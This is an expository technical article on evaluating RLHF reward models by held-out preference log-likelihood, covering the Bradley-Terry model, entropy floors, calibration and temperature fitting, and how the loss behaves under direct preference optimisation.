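# Held-out preference likelihood as a test of reward models, and what it says about the trained policy

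## Preference comparisons, reward models and the policies trained on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's choices between pairs of answers. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a helpful reply or a good summary. The classic version has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number rating the response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A developer with several candidate reward models would like to know which will produce the best language model before starting the second stage.

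*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from preference comparisons to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a task's objective from preferences between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of how language models are now trained, alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions by imitating examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Preferences still matter for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness.

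### What a comparison contains

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response a judge preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The label records that the judge preferred GPT-4's answer, but not why (the right name, the fuller sentence, the caution) or by how much.

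The responses usually come from language models, often including the one the developers are about to train. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from their current model, its earlier versions, several baselines and the people who wrote the posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking supplied a label for every pair in it, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons.

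Other sources of labels are cheaper. On the website Chatbot Arena, members of the public type their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Language models also do much of the labelling now. Some recent datasets are labelled without a judge. Lambert describes two projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in which every chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and every rejected response comes from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

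Human labels are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found the same rate among their project's own researchers, even though they had written the criteria. Any method that learns from such labels has to allow for the chance that another person would have chosen differently.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to allow for it is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item in a set of comparisons has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward *r*, the formula becomes

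$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *y*₁ is the chosen response and *y*₂ the rejected one, the difference in brackets is the reward margin. A margin of zero gives the observed label a probability of 50%. A margin of 1 gives it 73%, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. If the reward model has the pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −1, the observed label gets 27%.

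The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no probability, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether a reward of 4 on one prompt is better than a reward of 2 on another.

The Bradley-Terry formula also produces many labels that disagree with the rewards. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) took the rewards that one large reward model gave to 300,000 pairs of responses and drew labels at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In 33.6% of the pairs, the label favored the response with the lower reward, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with about a third of such labels.

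The model is a crude description of people's preferences. It puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In its basic form, it also treats all labellers as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues review extensions that give each labeller a reliability parameter or a personal reward function, but most reward models don't use them. Lambert considers the basic form a useful approximation that often works well.

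### Fitting a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a small layer that outputs a single number at the end of the text. They run the network on the prompt with the chosen response, then with the rejected response, and subtract the second number from the first. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this margin into a probability for the observed label, and training changes the network's parameters to raise the average logarithm of that probability. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two responses.

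Reward models overfit quickly. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the InstructGPT comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because the same response appeared in as many as eight pairs. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. One pass over the data remains the usual practice, according to Lambert.

### Using the reward model

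The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training of the language model. The developer draws N responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore takes N times as much computation to generate.

The alternative is to change the language model itself, which researchers in this setting call the policy. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response. Training starts from the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model normally taken after instruction tuning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

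Left alone, this process tends to find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and the full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In this case, it is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the response to π_ref's. The coefficient beta (β) sets how heavily divergence is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

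Best-of-N also moves away from the reference policy, but slowly. Its divergence is usually given as log N − (N−1)/N nats, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the starting point of their method:

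$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the best policy, π*, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is best because, for any policy π, the objective on a given prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and π*. Since the first term does not depend on π, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π and π* are the same.

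Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives the first a probability of 80% and the second 20%, and the second has a reward higher by 1. With beta at 1, the best policy gives the second response a probability of about 40%, so the worse response is still more likely. The second response's probability rises to about 65% with beta at 0.5 and above 99.9% with beta at 0.1. The best policy therefore depends on the reference policy and beta as well as the reward. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the best policy does too, however high the reward.

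Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, because Z(x) absorbs it, so the policy is unaffected by the comparisons leaving that constant undetermined. The size of the margins does affect the best policy, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. Best-of-N would pick the same response after the doubling, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

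In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by trial and error, and may stop well short of it. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues instead drew 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and applied the exponential weights to those.

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this solution. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities takes the place of a reward.

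### Measuring the trained policy

The reward model's own score is a poor measure of the finished policy because the policy was trained to increase that score. Researchers mostly use one of two other measures.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to an opponent's. The opponent can be the reference policy, another trained model or a set of human answers. Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries in their dataset as the opponent. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback had a win rate of 61%, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate such summaries.

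A win rate is hard to interpret unless you know the opponent and the judge. In the summary experiments, the feedback-trained models' win rate fell by about five percentage points once the researchers controlled for length, so some of their advantage came from length. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, describes it as "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same group of people whose labels trained it. A high score then shows that the policy has learned to please those labellers, which may include catering to any odd preferences they have. Language models now often serve as judges because they are cheap, but they also have biases that can affect the win rate.

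The second measure, gold reward, uses a reward model's scores in place of human judgements. Gao and colleagues wanted to track quality throughout training, which would have required an enormous number of human labels. Instead, they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score during training. At first both scores rose. Past a certain point the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, a stage they called over-optimisation.

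Aouad and colleagues repeated this design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The design allows precise measurement at almost any scale, but it measures agreement with another network. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that writes long answers will look successful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of DPO and related methods, instead uses win rate as judged by GPT-4 as a stand-in for gold reward.

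### The cost of a direct test

The surest way to compare two reward models is to train a policy with each and see which policy is better. Frick, Li and colleagues did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) and called it "prohibitively expensive". They drew 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and had nine reward models score all 128,000 responses. They built a preference dataset from each reward model's scores and trained a separate copy of Llama on each dataset with DPO. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three unmodified models for comparison, and visitors cast 12,190 votes.

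The choice of reward model affected how highly the trained copies were rated. The best copy scored 1216 on the site's rating scale, against 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, including the one trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters. The margins of error were around ten points either way, so the votes could not separate several of the copies from each other. Frick and colleagues stopped at nine reward models because of the cost.

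Even with ample funding, a test of this kind can't by itself show whether a disappointing policy is the fault of the reward model or of the training run. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the result depends on the training algorithm, the size of the policy, the amount of compute and many smaller settings.

A developer who adjusts a reward model every few days cannot train and test a new policy for each version. Kaufmann and colleagues note that one advantage of a separate reward model is that developers can evaluate it in isolation. They can set aside some comparisons before training, run the finished reward model on them and see how well its scores fit the labels, without training a policy. They need the result to also predict how good the policy will be.

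## Held-out log-likelihood of a reward model

The held-out preference log-likelihood of a reward model is the average logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probabilities it gives to the observed labels, on comparisons it has not seen:

$$\text{log-likelihood}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of held-out comparisons, and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses to the prompt *x*. Training maximises the same quantity on the training pairs. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so researchers usually report the negative of this quantity, called the held-out loss, where lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

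A reward model that always gives both responses the same reward assigns every label a probability of 50%, and its loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The loss is zero if the model assigns every label a probability of 100%, and it has no upper limit. When the two rewards differ by a margin of 3, the loss is 0.05 nats if the label agrees with the model and 3.05 nats if it doesn't. For bigger mistakes, the loss is nearly equal to the margin. A model can therefore pick the preferred response most of the time and still have an average loss above 0.693, if its margins are very large on the pairs it gets wrong.

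Real reward models have losses well above zero. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained 60 reward models on about 100,000 comparisons, using five training objectives and four kinds of label. On 11,535 pairs with new prompts, the average loss for each combination was between 0.511 and 0.534, after an adjustment for scale explained below. Accuracy was between 72% and 74%. A loss of 0.514 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the observed labels was about 60%.

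### The entropy floor

Part of this loss would remain however good the reward model became, because raters disagree. Take a pair for which a share *p* of raters would prefer response A, and let *q* be the probability that the reward model gives to A. The expected loss on a label from a randomly chosen rater has two parts:

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)\;=\;H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy H(*p*) equals −*p* log *p* − (1−*p*) log(1−*p*). It is the loss of a model that predicts *p* exactly. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The average of H(*p*) over the held-out pairs is the entropy floor, and a better reward model can reduce only the divergence.

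If 70% of raters prefer A to B, a reward model that predicts 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.611 nats, which is the entropy of the labels. A model that predicts 0.51 has a loss of 0.685, slightly below the 0.693 from predicting 0.50. A model that predicts 0.99 has a loss of 1.389, about twice the loss from predicting 0.50, because its loss is 4.6 on each of the 30% of labels that favor B. All three models score A higher, so they have the same pairwise accuracy of 70%.

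The rate at which raters agree gives a range for the floor, which can't be measured directly from a dataset with one label per pair. Two independent raters agree on a pair with probability *p*² + (1−*p*)². InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, that rate would imply a *p* of about 0.84 and a floor of 0.44 nats. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the floor would be 0.37. Any other mixture would give a floor between these two. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement at 60% to 75%, which allows floors from about 0.35 to 0.59.

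This range is wide compared with the differences between reward models. A loss of 0.51 could be mediocre on one dataset and, on another, so low that a model could reach it only by luck or because test data had leaked into training. Losses are comparable only between models tested on the same pairs.

Statisticians call randomness in the labels aleatoric uncertainty and a model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, explains that the usual Bradley-Terry setup assumes each response has a fixed reward and all the randomness comes from the rater's choice. Some researchers instead add random noise to the rewards, which flattens the logistic curve and moves every prediction towards 50%.

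The distinction matters when a developer decides which pairs to pay people to label. Melo and colleagues trained a set of small networks on top of a frozen language model and used disagreement among them as a sign that the model had more to learn about a pair. Their method, which also favored unfamiliar prompts, needed about a third fewer labels than random selection to reach the same held-out log-likelihood on summaries of Reddit posts. A version that chose pairs by total uncertainty did much worse. Total uncertainty is also high for pairs on which people disagree, and another label on such a pair improves the model little.

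### Shifts, scale and temperature

The formula depends only on margins, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the held-out loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of usefulness.

The freedom to shift rewards is a problem for methods that compare several reward models. *RewardUQ* estimates uncertainty in some of its models from the spread of rewards across an ensemble. Two ensemble members can agree on every margin but differ by 10 on every reward, and that difference would be mistaken for high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training term that pulls rewards towards zero.

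Multiplying every reward by a positive constant preserves the order of the responses, and so the accuracy, but changes the probabilities and therefore the loss. The models in the worked example had margins of 0.04, 0.85 and 4.60 on the same pair, and rescaling could turn any of these margins into any other.

A developer can separate the scale of the rewards from the rest of the model's performance by fitting a temperature, a single positive number *T* that divides every margin. The predicted probability becomes σ(margin/*T*). The developer chooses the *T* with the lowest loss on a separate calibration set, as *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes for classifiers in general. Predictions move towards 50% when *T* is above 1 and towards 0% or 100% when it is below 1.

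At the best temperature, the model's average confidence on the calibration set equals its accuracy, when both are weighted by the size of each pair's margin. Fitting the temperature corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence, but a single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about poetry and underconfident about code. The calibration pairs must be separate from the pairs used for the final score. Otherwise, the temperature is fitted to the same labels used to score the model.

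Lin and colleagues trained some reward models on ordinary labels, which treat the chosen response as certain to win, and others on softened labels, which give it a probability between 90% and 100%. With the standard Bradley-Terry loss, softening shrank the average margin by 10% to 18% but changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then fitted a temperature for each model on 11,026 pairs and tested it on 11,535 others. After this adjustment for scale, the models predicted preferences about equally well, with a loss of 0.514 for ordinary labels and between 0.513 and 0.515 for the three kinds of softened labels.

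Some reward models need rescaling before their margins can be read as probabilities. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on users' reactions in real conversations, and its scores run from 1 to 4. The largest possible margin is 3, so the plain Bradley-Terry formula could never give a probability above 95%. The paper instead used σ(*a* × margin + *b*), fitting *a* and *b* on half of a benchmark and checking the result on the other half. The parameter *a* is the inverse of a temperature. For preference pairs, *b* should be zero, because otherwise the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A do not add up to one.

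The loss is worth reporting both before and after fitting a temperature. The difference is the loss caused by a badly chosen scale, and the remaining loss depends on the order and relative size of the margins. The original scale still matters for training a policy, since doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving beta. In DPO, beta sets the scale of the implicit rewards.

### Accuracy, Brier score and calibration error

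Papers often report three other measures alongside the held-out loss. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. The Brier score is the average of (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the probability given to the observed label. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by predicted probability. It then averages the gap between each bin's mean prediction and the share of its cases in which the predicted event happened, weighting each bin by its size.

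The table gives the expected values for a held-out set made up entirely of pairs like the one in the worked example, in which 70% of raters prefer A.

| Predicted probability for A | Held-out loss | Brier score | Calibration error | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.685 | 0.246 | 0.19 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.29 | 70% |

The expected Brier score is *p*(1−*p*) + (*p*−*q*)², so like the held-out loss it has a floor, which it reaches when the prediction *q* equals the true probability *p*. The two differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score of a single pair can't exceed 1, while its log loss has no limit. If a rater clicks the wrong button on one pair in a thousand and the model has a margin of −10 on those pairs, they add 0.01 to the average log loss and 0.001 to the Brier score. The increase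 in log loss is more than five times the spread between Lin and colleagues' four models with the standard objective.

Lin and colleagues tested 20 combinations of objective and label type, and the loss and the Brier score ranked the models in nearly the same order. Accuracy matched less closely, since the combination with the second-highest accuracy had only the eighth-lowest loss, but the differences were tiny and may be noise. These results don't settle the separate dispute over whether accuracy is a better guide to the policy.

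Calibration error measures something narrower. A reward model that predicts 50% for every pair is useless but has no calibration error, because each response wins half the time if the order of the pair is random. Calibration error can also change sharply when the model hardly changes. Changing the predictions in the table's top row from 0.51 to 0.50 would reduce it from 0.19 to zero, because both orders of each pair would then fall into the same bin.

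A model can also be well calibrated on average while missing real differences between pairs. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A in half the pairs and 50% prefer it in the other half, and a model predicts 0.70 for all of them. Its calibration error is zero because the average is right, but its loss is 0.611, above the entropy floor of 0.509. Held-out loss reflects both miscalibration and failure to distinguish between pairs, so it is more complete than calibration error but harder to interpret by itself.

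Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so the first response is always the preferred one. This has to be corrected before computing a calibration error, so *RewardUQ* enters each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. The held-out loss doesn't need this correction because both orders give the same value.

### Building the held-out set

A dataset often contains several pairs for each prompt. The Reddit data that Melo and colleagues used for training had 92,858 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or between six and seven pairs per prompt. If a developer split such a dataset randomly by pair, almost every test prompt would also appear in the training set, often with one of the same responses. A model trained on pairs in which A beat B and B beat C could then rank A above C from memory. Developers can prevent this by keeping all the pairs from one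 prompt on the same side of the split. Lin and colleagues separated their training and evaluation data this way, and did the same for their calibration and test sets.

Developers also have to decide how much weight to give each prompt. In the InstructGPT data, averaging over pairs would give a ranking of nine responses six times the weight of a ranking of four. Lin and colleagues averaged within each prompt, then across prompts. This measures performance on a random prompt, whereas averaging over pairs measures performance on a random comparison. Both methods are reasonable, but they can give different numbers.

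#### Ties and multiple raters

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A developer can drop tied pairs, which makes the test set look more clear-cut than people's opinions are. A developer can instead count a tie as half a win for each response. The loss on a tied pair is then at least 0.693, so including ties raises the lowest average loss a reward model can achieve.

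Some newer reward models allow for ties. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the chosen response wins if its rating is higher. Two responses can receive the same rating, so the probabilities of winning and losing don't add up to one. If such a model spread its probability evenly over the ratings, it would give each response a 44% chance of winning. Its loss on pairs without ties would be 0.811, compared with 0.693 for a Bradley-Terry model that gave each response a 50% chance. Comparing the two losses would be unfair unless the developer first divided the probability of a tie between the two responses.

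Several raters per pair make the score more precise. If seven out of ten prefer A, the developer can use 0.7 as the label and compute −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1−*q*), which equals the average loss over the ten separate labels. The spread of votes also helps estimate the entropy floor. With only a few votes per pair, the estimate will be too low, because three raters will sometimes all agree on a pair that divides the wider population.

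Replacing individual votes with the majority choice changes the probability a reward model should predict. If 70% of people prefer A, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will prefer A about 78% of the time. A reward model that correctly predicts 70% for individual raters would look underconfident on the majority labels. The lowest expected log loss a model can achieve also depends on its inputs. A model given the rater's identity could, in principle, achieve a lower loss than is possible for a model given only the text.

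#### Length and formatting

A low held-out loss can come partly from features that developers want the reward model to ignore. Length is the best-known example. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists the tendency to give longer responses higher scores among the limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models. If the longer response wins 60% of the comparisons in a dataset, a model that uses only length can reach a loss of 0.673. That is 0.02 nats better than guessing, a difference nearly as large as the whole range of losses among Lin and colleagues' models. Two useful checks are to report the loss of a length-only model on the same pairs and the reward model's loss on pairs of similar length.

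Lin and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity by editing responses and scoring them again. One set of edits changed only the formatting, such as adding a heading or turning the text into a blockquote. Another changed the length, the tone or how much agreement the response expressed. In one group of models, the average margin between the chosen and rejected responses was a little over 1. Formatting edits moved the reward by about 0.17 on average, and the other edits moved it by about 0.48. Some of the 0.48 may be justified, since cutting a response nearly in half can remove useful content, but the formatting edits left the words unchanged.

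A test set in which style and quality usually go together won't reveal whether a reward model relies on style. Peng and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard section tests whether a reward model can identify the better response regardless of style and length. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 was 94% accurate on the older RewardBench but 42% accurate on the hard section, which is worse than guessing.

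#### Standard errors

The loss varies a lot from pair to pair. In the worked example, even the perfect model has a loss of 0.36 on some labels and 1.20 on others, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The standard error of the mean loss is therefore about 0.012 on 1,000 independent pairs and about 0.004 on 11,535. The mean losses of the four models that Lin and colleagues trained with the standard objective differed by less than 0.002, which is smaller than either standard error.

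Testing two models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because much of the noise affects both. The developer computes the difference in loss on each pair and then the standard error of the average difference. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so the calculation should treat each prompt as a unit. Lin and colleagues did this by resampling prompts and training runs 50,000 times. They compared softened labels that stayed with their own pairs against the same labels shuffled among pairs. The matched labels gave a lower loss under all five objectives, but every confidence interval for the difference included zero. They also had only three training runs per model, and so had limited information about how much the results depended on chance in training.

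### Calibration of reward models in 2026

*RewardUQ* tested four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to a reward model. The first trained 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model, and the second trained eight sets of lightweight adjustments to the language model itself. The third switched off random parts of a DPO-trained model and compared the results. The fourth used a single linear layer and statistically estimated the uncertainty in its weights. The base models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the researchers tested the two methods that needed the most computation only up to 4 billion.

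The researchers chose training settings on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training pairs. They kept only settings with a calibration error of at most 0.05 on the validation data and ranked these by a score that combined accuracy and confidence. The final test was on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and calibration errors there mostly stayed below 0.10. Smaller models made more predictions near 50%, and their predictions further from 50% were slightly overconfident. The researchers attribute the diminishing returns from larger models partly to overconfidence.

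They also tested the upper and lower limits that each model put on its probabilities. These errors were typically below 0.04, but this test is easier to pass because it counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the limits, so a model with very wide limits can do well. The largest version of the 20-network method, built on a general-purpose language model, did much worse than the smaller ones.

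Calibration errors from different studies may not measure the same thing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an error of 26.7% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, 10.6% after its main training method and 5.2% after an additional step. These errors are for placing responses in the right quality tier (bad, normal or good), with labels that GPT-4o and human reviewers had checked. They cannot be compared with the 0.10 from *RewardUQ*, which is for predicting the probability that one response beats another.

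In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested all the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in this benchmark comes with four responses, one of them correct. The researchers left out the "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct. For each prompt, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, to convert the four rewards into the probability that each response was the best. They then pooled the predictions for all four positions into ten equal-width bins and computed the calibration error.

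Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The ranking by calibration error correlated most strongly, though imperfectly, with the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it correlated most with safety and spotting off-topic answers, and least with mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality in the first two categories is a matter of degree, whereas a small mistake can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

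This result calls for caution. A model that gave every response a probability of 25% would have no calibration error, since one response in four is correct. The test also used the rewards at their original scale, so fitting a temperature to each model could change the models' ranking. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each reward by the sum of the four, without the exponentials that Bradley-Terry rewards require, so anyone repeating the test would need to check whether the code includes them.

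The benchmark's labels also differ from human preferences. If 70% of people prefer the correct answer to a question, a reward model that has learned their preferences perfectly should give that answer a 70% probability of being preferred. On a benchmark where the correct answer always counts as the winner, that model looks underconfident. Neither team trained policies to see whether calibration made a difference. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to keep its effects separate from the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and Thies and colleagues leave the effect on fine-tuned language models to future work.

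## Held-out log-likelihood under direct preference optimisation, and what the reference policy does in it

A model trained with DPO outputs probabilities for text and has no separate output for reward. Its held-out loss uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model's, but the reward is calculated by comparing the trained policy's probabilities with the reference policy's. A low loss therefore means that training made the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones than they were under the reference policy. The trained policy can still give the rejected responses higher probabilities than the chosen ones.

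### The implicit reward

For a given reward, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues worked backwards from this formula. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is positive for responses that training made more probable and negative for those it made less probable. A DPO policy is already the best policy for its own implicit reward, so there is no second stage of reinforcement learning that could fail to find it.

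The second term, β log Z(x), contains Z(x), which nobody can compute. The term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the formula compares two of them. It doesn't cancel between prompts. Suppose every possible response to one prompt is equally excellent and every possible response to another is equally poor. The best policy matches the reference policy on both prompts, so every implicit reward is zero, even though the first prompt's responses are better.

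Leaving out the second term doesn't limit the preferences that DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that any reward function can be shifted by a constant for each prompt so that it equals the implicit reward of some policy. So in principle a DPO model can reach the same entropy floor as an ordinary reward model. Experiments are needed to show how well implicit rewards work on unfamiliar responses.

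DPO fixes the constant for each prompt automatically, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) instead requires the average reward to be zero over a fixed set of responses. The method needs this requirement because it adds a term to the likelihood for the highest penalised reward that any policy could achieve, and adding 10 to every reward would raise that term by 10 without changing any predicted preference. The held-out loss is the same under either convention.

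### The loss as a difference between two log-ratios

Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss on one held-out pair:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The first log-ratio measures how much more probable the chosen response is than the rejected one under the trained policy, and the second measures the same under the reference policy. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities, each a sum over the tokens of a response. A developer can compute the two reference values once and store them.

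Training normally starts with a policy identical to the reference policy. Both log-ratios are then zero, so the margin is zero on every pair and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. This starting loss is the same for any model, whether the reference policy ranks every pair correctly or incorrectly. The DPO loss measures change since the start of preference training, so it contains no information about how good the model was to begin with.

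If a developer runs DPO again on the same labels with the trained policy as the new reference, the loss therefore goes back to 0.693, although the policy hasn't changed. Fitting the labels equally well a second time would then shift the policy's log-ratios by the same amount again.

The following pair shows how the loss and the policy's own probabilities can point in opposite directions. The numbers are log-probabilities.

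| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| Trained policy | −62 | −57 | −5 |
| Change | −2 | −7 | +5 |

With beta at 0.1, the reward margin is 0.5. The predicted probability of the observed label is 62% and the loss is 0.474, clearly better than the 0.693 for a margin of zero. But the trained policy still gives the rejected response about 148 times the probability of the chosen one. Under the reference policy the factor was about 22,000, and the loss is lower because training reduced it. Without the reference terms, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss 0.974.

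Both responses became less probable in this example. A fall in the probability of the chosen response is called likelihood displacement, and the loss doesn't measure it. Subtracting another 30 from both of the policy's log-probabilities would leave the loss at 0.474.

The factor of 148 matters only if it reflects how the policy treats similar responses. A log-probability of −57 is less than one chance in a trillion trillion, so in practice the policy will never write either of these exact texts.

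### When a good loss means a correct ranking

There are two ways to count this pair. Pairwise accuracy counts it as correct, because the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Policy ranking accuracy counts it as wrong, because the policy gives the chosen response the lower probability. Rearranging the formula for the margin shows how the two are related:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}+\frac{\text{margin}}{\beta}$$

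Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, used this relationship to work out how low the loss has to be before the policy ranks a pair correctly. Let *c* be the rejected response's log-probability minus the chosen response's under the reference policy, which is 10 in the example. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

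$$\text{loss}\;\le\;-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The policy's log-ratio has to be at least zero, so the margin has to be at least β*c*. In the example β*c* is 1, so the loss can be at most 0.313. The actual loss of 0.474 is too high.

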